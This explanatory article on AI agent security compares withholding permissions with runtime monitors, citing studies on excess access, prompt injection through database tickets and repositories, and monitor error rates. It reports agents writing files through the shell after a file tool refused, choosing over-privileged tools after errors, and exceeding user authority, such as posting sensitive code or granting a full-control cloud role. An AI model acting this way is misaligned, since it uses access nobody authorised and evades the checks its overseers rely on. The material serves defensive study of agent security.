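# Using runtime monitors to make up for overly broad AI agent permissions

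## What are the two ways to limit an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a person's behalf through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending email. People who deploy an agent can limit the harm it does in two ways. The first is to withhold access, so that a harmful action fails even if the model attempts it. The second is to grant access and have a person or another program monitor the agent and try to stop harmful actions. Real systems usually combine the two, and much of the debate about agent security is about how far monitoring can make up for giving an agent access it doesn't need.

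A hypothetical company's agent reads customer support tickets and summarizes them every morning. It reaches the tickets with a database credential that can also delete customer records, because an engineer copied the credential from an old maintenance script. One way to limit the agent is to replace the credential with one that can only read tickets. The other is to keep the credential, since the agent may get other jobs later, and add a monitor that inspects each database command and blocks the ones that look wrong. On most mornings the two set-ups behave identically. If the agent ever sends a command to delete a customer record, the database rejects it under the first set-up, but under the second the record is deleted unless the monitor blocks the command.

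The example is close to a real one. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the group General Analysis in which a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) Cursor's database role bypasses the row-by-row access rules, and Cursor also reads whatever customers typed into their tickets. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, by the database company Supabase, explains that an attacker could put instructions into a data field, causing the agent to fetch private data and write it back where the attacker can see it.

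### Tool calls, permissions and monitors

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Willison's definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the runtime sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with text. If the text contains a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), the runtime executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model replies again. This repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches a step limit. Because the model only produces text, any limit on an agent's actions has to apply between that text and its effect on the world.

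A credential is the password, key or token that the runtime presents to another system. A permission is one form of access that comes with it, such as reading or writing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that holding a working credential is different from having a person's authority for a given action. When the ticket agent deletes a customer, its credential is valid, but nobody asked for the deletion and the database cannot detect that.

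A structural constraint makes an action impossible whatever the agent decides. Examples are a missing permission and a sandbox, which confines a program to chosen files, network addresses and system functions. Pirch and colleagues want agent security to rest on structural constraints because they treat the model as a wholly untrusted component that an attacker can cause to produce any output.

A runtime monitor is a person or program that judges an agent's actions while the agent works. A blocking monitor decides whether to allow an action before it runs. This monitor can be the agent's user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a manual mode in which the company's coding agent asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. An alerting monitor lets the action run and reports it afterwards. In the ticket example, a blocking monitor holds the delete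 command until it reaches a verdict. With an alerting monitor, an engineer gets a message after the record has been deleted, which may be good enough if there is a backup.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared relying on alerts alone to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They thought the approach could work where knowing about a loss lets the owner make it harmless, as when an army learns that the enemy has its plan and draws up a new one. They also reported that computer systems seldom used it, because a break-in leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces. A company whose customer list has leaked is in a worse position than the army because it cannot make the leak harmless by replacing the list.

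### Least privilege and the reference monitor

In the same 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the usual statement of least privilege, which is that each program and each user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. It also shortens investigations, because only the programs that hold a misused privilege need an audit.

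Another of their principles is that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of what to allow tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, while a mistake in a list of what to refuse tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed for a long time. The second team's monitor works by exclusion, so a harmful command that it fails to recognise goes to the database.

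Governments now explicitly apply least privilege to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, calls strict adherence to the principle critical and advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

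Least privilege is a principle about what to grant, and the classic account of how to enforce a grant is even older. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if one of them was malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be thought of as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and permissions in the cells. The first team's row for the ticket agent has "read" under tickets and nothing under customers, while the second team's row has "delete" under customers.

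Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must resist tampering, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it on every access. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

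The study then tried these on a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the user's behalf. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

Agents repeat the mistake of checking one route and leaving another open. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. With permission prompts switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. None of these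 runs involved an attack; the agent found another way to finish its task.

A reference monitor also enforces only the table it has. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against installed rules using code with mathematical proofs, notes that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. Even a flawless reference monitor in the second team's database would allow the deletion, because somebody wrote "delete" in the table. The team's other monitor has to catch a mistake in the table.

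### Why a model that judges actions is different

The first team's database and the second team's monitor both check the delete command at run time, when it arrives, but they reach a decision differently. The database looks up a permission that somebody set in advance. If the monitor is itself a language model, as many now are, it judges this particular command in this particular situation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls model-based guardrails "neural" and rule-based ones "symbolic". A neural guardrail makes a harmful action less likely, while a symbolic one can rule it out, provided that someone can write the rule.

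Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to defences for agents. Rules in the agent's own instructions ("never delete anything") met none of them, because the model may not follow the rule and because injected text reaches the model in the same input as the rule. A sandbox on the host machine met all three. A model used as a monitor fell in between. It sits outside the agent, which helps, but nobody can show in advance that it will judge correctly, and its input includes text that the agent wrote.

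They also ran the monitors that ship with Codex CLI and Claude Code, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol as the judge. When the judge returned unusable output or no answer, both products blocked the action, which is the safe way to fail. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions it was given, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. It classed the remaining action, on a harmless test file, as "irreversible local destruction". The researchers did not try to trick either monitor into approving something dangerous, so they have argued but not shown that an agent's text could sway the verdict.

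Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a model's. The judging model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, so that neither the agent's arguments nor a planted instruction can lead the judging model to approve a bad action. This removes much of the risk, though the agent can still influence the judging model through the tool calls it writes. Willison noted that auto mode became the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in 2026, so judgement by a model is already an ordinary way of controlling agents.

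Rules have a weakness that judgement addresses. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant, and a table of permissions doesn't record that. If the ticket agent's job included deleting accounts on request, it would need the delete permission, and someone or something would still have to judge each time whether the customer had asked. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of rules in a simulated society of agents, favours enforcement by construction wherever a rule allows it, but leaves harms that depend on how a permitted action is interpreted to monitoring and the model's own training. A monitor can only estimate intent, however, and *Kairos* (2026), which describes another system for checking agents' actions, points out that a monitor limited to yes or no must then err either by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through.

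### Errors and blast radius

Those errors have standard names. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Suppose the second team's monitor sees 20,000 harmless commands in a year and blocks 100 of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Suppose it also sees 20 harmful commands and passes 3. Its false-negative rate is 15%. Making the monitor more suspicious usually lowers the second number and raises the first. (How much work the flags create depends as well on how rare harmful commands are, the base rate.)

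The read-only credential blocks every deletion, which doesn't interfere with anyone's work as long as the agent only writes summaries. If the job changes to include deletions, the credential will block legitimate ones too until an engineer changes it.

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds. With the read-only credential, the worst case is that the agent exposes every ticket, which is serious if it can also send messages to the outside. With the broad credential, the worst case is the loss of every customer record. The monitor makes this loss less likely but doesn't limit its size, because a single database command that the monitor misses can empty a whole table.

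### Why an agent might do harm

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could lead to a deleted customer record. The first is overeagerness, where the agent tries to finish its task by taking a step its user never authorised. The ticket agent might find two records that seem to be for the same customer and delete one to tidy the summary. Another is an honest mistake, such as confusing the live database with a test copy. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

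Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent, such as a support ticket containing an instruction to erase a rival's account. The model might also be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, but that was when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the judging in auto mode, and newer models have come out.

The read-only credential gives the same result in all four cases, so nobody has to work out which one it was. A monitor can also block all four, but some are harder to recognise than others. Anthropic finds overeager actions tricky because they involve no hostile reasoning and look like sensible problem-solving. Its classifier therefore has to check whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower test than whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, deleting a duplicate record arguably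 serves the goal of a clean summary, even if the user didn't authorise it.

For the ticket agent, withholding permission to delete is clearly the better choice, because writing summaries doesn't require it. Many agents have broader jobs, and their owners can't as easily predict which permissions they will need. When can a monitor make up for a permission that should not have been granted?

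## Why do agents hold more access than their tasks need?

The ticket agent could delete customers because an engineer reused a credential that happened to be available. Organisations gave out access this way long before they had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two figures that need some explanation: cloud accounts use only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too many.

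### Excess access before agents

The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments covering the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Microsoft compared the permissions that identities (people, programs or machines with an account) held with the ones they used. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", which hold every permission. There were over 40,000 permissions, so a super admin would have to use more than 400 to reach 1%. The figure therefore reflects dormant accounts and blanket grants more than unused permissions in a typical active account. Some unused permissions may also be necessary, such as permission to restore a backup. Microsoft, which was selling software for trimming permissions, put the share of permissions used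 at 2% for the following year in its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* and classed half of the granted permissions as high-risk.

The other figure, 99.8%, is about GitHub, where developers store and share code. GitHub can run automated jobs called workflows, for example to test each change to a project. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 of them. At the time, GitHub let every workflow write to the project's code unless a developer set a "permissions" field. Only about 900 workflows (0.2%) had one, so the other 99.8% could write to the code by default.

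Koishybayev and colleagues argued that testing and publishing code rarely involves changing it, but they did not check whether each workflow needed write access. Some probably did, because the team found projects by searching public activity logs for actions by the account that workflows use. The 99.8% is best read as a measure of how rarely people change a default.

In February 2023, GitHub called its default workflow permissions too permissive and switched to read-only access for new organisations and repositories, but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). Four months later, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need (GitHub, 2023). Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular projects that predated the change. The share that specified no permissions fell only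 from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

### Inherited access and unpredictable tasks

Agents often start with access that somebody set up for another purpose. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 74% of survey respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. More than half reported that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. These figures are impressions rather than counts of permissions, but they fit how people set up agents, since letting an agent use an existing account is easier than designing a new one.

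Agents that work through people's accounts can inherit many permissions those people don't use. *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), from Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, reports that 2.4 million users of business applications used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. An employee who has never exported the payroll is unlikely to do it by accident, but an agent working through the same account may have the export among the tools it chooses from.

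Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's access token. With a common type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can write. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. GitHub also offers narrower tokens, and one of those would have stopped a reported attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to publish material from private ones. But the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository.

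The unpredictability of agents is probably the hardest cause of excess access to remove. An engineer who writes an ordinary program can work out which permissions it uses. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and an error halfway through can lead it to take steps nobody planned for. A fixed set of permissions therefore has to cover every task the agent might get, which makes it too broad for almost any single task.

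Add-ons are another source of excess access. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them (about one in ten) went beyond what their job required. Slightly more than half of these took unnecessary actions, and the rest collected unnecessary data.

### How users loosen the limits

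When an agent starts with tight limits, its users often relax them. In Claude Code's manual mode, users can write allow-rules that let matching shell commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

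Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. A Python program can delete files, read passwords and send data over the network, so permission to run any Python program is close to permission to do anything the user's account can do.

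Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes both users who silenced one harmless command and users who silenced everything. The 25% of interactive sessions that started with prompts off are clearer evidence of people working without the check. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts with its own AI monitor, but they are based on users' behavior rather than survey answers.

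An allow-rule in Claude Code removes the user as a monitor who can block matching commands, but it doesn't extend what the user's account can reach. In OpenAI's Codex, a similar rule also removes a structural constraint by letting matching commands run outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its protections off.

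Trębacz and colleagues say agents get overly broad access because narrower permissions interrupt users. By default, Codex's sandbox lets it edit files only in a chosen folder and blocks network access, so it may have to stop and ask before fetching a web page. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and in manual mode each would have interrupted someone. Users approve nearly all such requests, so a broad permission rule seems to have no downside for them and lets the agent work while they do something else.

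In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, some interviewees were less comfortable letting an agent write than read, and one would probably change system settings themselves rather than let an agent do it. But 57.0% of survey respondents were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 55.1% were more likely to do so if safeguards constrained risky actions. If people act on that second answer, adding a monitor could lead them to grant more access, which would offset some of the safety the monitor provides.

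A surplus permission like the ticket agent's has no visible effect until something goes wrong, so there is little pressure to remove it. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Cequence Security and the research firm EMA in which 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no unnecessary access. The same survey found that two-thirds of agents relied on broader standing permissions, which people reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

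### Do agents use the excess?

Surplus access would matter less if agents left it unused, as most employees do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios, to test whether agents do this. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have modest privileges, and the other three have wider access, make longer-lasting changes or skip a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the checks.

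Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient for the task, so an agent never needed a powerful one. The researchers also made the modest tools return temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent picked a tool before every sufficient tool with less privilege had been tried and ruled out.

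Within five turns, six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made such choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in another 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and isolated the effect of errors on three of them. Qwen3-8B chose an over-privileged tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, and in 56.6% when there were temporary errors. A larger Qwen model went from 6.1% to 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no increase, but after an error it often called a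 tool that didn't exist.

Anthropic describes two similar cases from real internal work. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked both attempts. The second case shows that an agent can create excess access for others as well as use its own.

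The benchmark's definition leaves out many uses of powerful tools. It doesn't count a switch to a powerful tool once the agent has tried all three modest ones, even though retrying any of them would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every scenario in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point, which raised the rate for the model Kimi K2.5 from 18.0% to 87.3%. Some of those late switches are defensible, since an agent that has seen three tools fail can't know that the errors are temporary. A careful person might still retry a modest tool before using a powerful one.

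These rates only partly carry over to real work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that the scenarios only offer tools that can replace one another, whereas real tools often complement each other and a task may need the more powerful one.

### Instructions, labels and training

General safety training teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, which appears to be a different skill from choosing a tool with no more access than a legitimate task needs. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method for this training to two small models. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

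Telling agents what to do worked better. Parkinson and colleagues instructed them to follow least privilege and advised them to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level. Separately, they labelled each tool as able to read, write or administer, with a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each of the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point.

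| Model | Neither | Labels only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone look much better on the benchmark's own measure, where they cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of that improvement came from delaying the switch to a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, the unaided model tried one modest tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three modest tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

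Irrelevant labels in the same format, giving each tool's response time, didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any model. The agents were therefore responding to the information about privilege and not just to extra text. DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret because it often ended a scenario without using any tool, though less often when it had labels. Claude had a low rate of over-privileged choices, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each lower-privilege tool once and then reported the failure.

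Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models to prefer modest tools. They first showed the models worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in practice runs. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three reached 18.9%. All three kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. However, the training allowed the models to switch to a powerful tool after enough attempts with modest ones, and the benchmark's measure doesn't count late switches. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models delaying the switch, as it did with labels.

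These methods all make an agent less likely to use access it doesn't need, so a monitor has fewer harmful actions to catch. But the agent keeps its powerful tools and could still do as much damage with them.

### Acting beyond the user's instructions

An agent can also use an ordinary tool to do something its user never asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of such cases that expands 44 documented incidents into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that would exceed the user's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

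The researchers designed every task so that the agent could take the unauthorised actions but did not need them to finish. The agent could also ask a simulated user questions. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The tests covered 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorisation.

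Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. The four models are newer than most of those in the tool-choice studies, and three of them completed about 95% of the tasks. Completed runs included an unauthorised action about as often as runs overall, at 19.1%.

Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation that invites overstepping, and many everyday tasks contain no such situation. Their results therefore don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. However, they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they may have missed other oversteps. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

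Agents exceeded their authority about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in their material did (17.6%), so a monitor that looks only for attacks would miss the more common problem. A monitor that looks only for damage would miss the 36.6% of oversteps that came from tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm.

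Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not, so the agents that asked may have been more careful to begin with. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the instruction. A real user has to stop work to answer, and these interruptions are why many people turned the prompts off.

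## How does broad access change a monitor's workload and accuracy?

When an agent gets more access, its monitor has more actions to classify, and most of the extra actions are harmless. The monitor will flag some of these harmless actions by mistake. If harmful actions are rare enough, nearly all of its alarms will be false, even if it classifies almost every action correctly.

### Precision and the base rate

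Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. It depends on the base rate of harmful actions (b) and on the monitor's false-positive rate (f) and miss rate (m). Suppose a monitor judges N actions. Of these, Nb are harmful, and the monitor misses a share m of them, so it raises Nb(1 − m) correct alarms. The other N(1 − b) actions are harmless, and it flags a share f of them, which adds N(1 − b)f false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

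precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

If harmful actions are very rare, a monitor's precision is roughly b(1 − m) / f, where b is the fraction of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate. Halving the false-positive rate therefore almost doubles precision, while eliminating a 17% miss rate would raise it by only about a fifth.

People tend to ignore b when they judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

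Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A small network might log 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught only 70% of them would have 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such detectors more than missed attacks do. He compared published results with the 1-in-100,000 standard and found that several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close.

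Tests of agent monitors can understate the share of alarms that are false by including far more attacks than a monitor would encounter in use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one 87.9% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, and if 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% would be.

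*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, adjusts for the base rate. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful and requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. None of the tested models met both requirements. A monitor that just met them would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, so if only 1 action in 100,000 were harmful, its precision would be below 0.03%.

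### A fleet that makes a million calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor reviews every call with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode. On average, it catches 8.3 of the harmful calls each day and misses the other 1.7. It also flags about 4,000 harmless calls, so 0.2% of its alarms are correct. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, the reviews take 334 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people.

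The company then puts its agents in a sandbox that contains all but 7.2% of their calls, the share in the sample from Trębacz and colleagues. The monitor reviews only the 72,000 calls that cross the boundary. Suppose 5 of the 10 harmful calls are among them and the sandbox makes the other 5 harmless. The monitor now raises about 288 false alarms a day, its precision is 1.4%, and reviewing the alarms takes 24 hours of staff time, or three people's work. The number of harmful calls that succeed falls from 1.7 to 0.85 a day.

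| Calls under review | False-positive rate | Harmful calls among them | False alarms | Harmful calls caught | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 10 | 4,000 | 8.3 | 0.2% | 334 |
| 72,000 at the boundary | 0.4% | 5 | 288 | 4.2 | 1.4% | 24 |
| 72,000 at the boundary | 1% | 5 | 720 | 4.2 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 72,000, if harmful calls shrink in proportion | 0.4% | 0.72 | 288 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 24 |

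The example's 0.4% and 17% rates come from Anthropic's monitor, while its boundary share comes from OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI's reviewer rejected about 1% of requests, which is the basis for the third row. The number of harmful calls is invented, as is the assumption that the sandbox contains half of them. The staff hours are based on a person checking every flag, which neither company requires.

As the last row shows, a smaller workload doesn't by itself make alarms more reliable. If the sandbox removed the same proportion of harmful and harmless calls, the base rate would stay at 1 in 100,000 and precision at 0.2%. Precision rises in the second row because the sandbox removes 93% of the harmless calls but only half of the harmful ones, which raises the base rate to 1 in 14,400.

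This makes precision a poor measure of safety. A better sandbox might let only one harmful call reach the boundary every ten days. Precision would then fall to 0.03% because there would be so few harmful calls to catch, but a harmful call would succeed only about once every 59 days.

The comparison also assumes that the sandbox makes the other five calls harmless. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. If those five calls deleted work that the agent was allowed to edit, all five would succeed, and the company would have 5.85 harmful calls a day instead of 1.7.

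### The error rates can change too

The second row also assumes that the monitor is as accurate at the boundary as it was on all calls. It may be less accurate there, because a sandbox mostly removes easy cases such as reading a file in the project. In the extreme case, none of the contained calls would have set off an alarm, so all 4,000 false alarms would come from the 72,000 boundary calls, a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Staff would have as much work as before, and precision would fall to 0.1%. With these numbers, the sandbox improves precision only if the false-positive rate at the boundary stays below about 2.8%.

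A monitor can raise many more false alarms on harder cases. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. With 2% of sessions hijacked, 11.7% of the sessions it flagged would be real hijackings if the harmless ones were all ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all difficult. A monitor's published false-positive rate is a weak guide to its performance at a boundary unless the test used similar traffic.

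With broad access, the monitor may also have to infer where the user's authority ends. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another user's files, and the monitor approved, although the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted.

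On these tasks, Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. Codex's missed 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's missed 80% and blocked 31%. An alarm is evidence that an action is out of scope only if the monitor flags out-of-scope actions more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's monitor flagged 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, so if out-of-scope actions were rare, an alarm would make an action only about 1.25 times as likely to be out of scope. The other two monitors flagged authorised actions more often than out-of-scope ones. The samples were small, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

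The researchers then added a statement to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the monitors blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised actions. This is close to a best case, since the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, but it suggests that many of the errors came from missing rules rather than poor judgement. Someone who can write down that an agent may delete only Alex's files in the test environment can sometimes also issue a credential with that limit, so that no monitor has to interpret the rule.

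Using a stronger model as the monitor didn't reliably help. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude Code's judge with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. This happened only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

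Many monitors score each action and raise an alarm above a threshold. Lowering it reduces misses at the price of more false alarms.

Auto mode's first stage is a quick filter that Anthropic instructs to err on the side of blocking. On its own, the filter has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

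A cautious monitor takes less staff time to run when access is narrower. If the fleet used only the first stage to review every call, its staff would face 85,000 false alarms a day and catch about one more harmful call than before. That extra catch would take about 6,500 hours of work. At the sandbox boundary, the first stage alone would produce 6,120 false alarms, and each extra catch would take about 930 hours.

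A more sensitive monitor is worth the extra false alarms only if the additional catches prevent enough damage. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) combines the base rate of intrusions, the detector's two error rates and the relative cost of the two errors to find the setting with the lowest expected cost. In one example, missing an intrusion cost 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The best policy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million was an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% were. Between those rates, the best threshold became more sensitive as intrusions became more common, so a company that changes its agents' permissions may also need to adjust its monitor's threshold.

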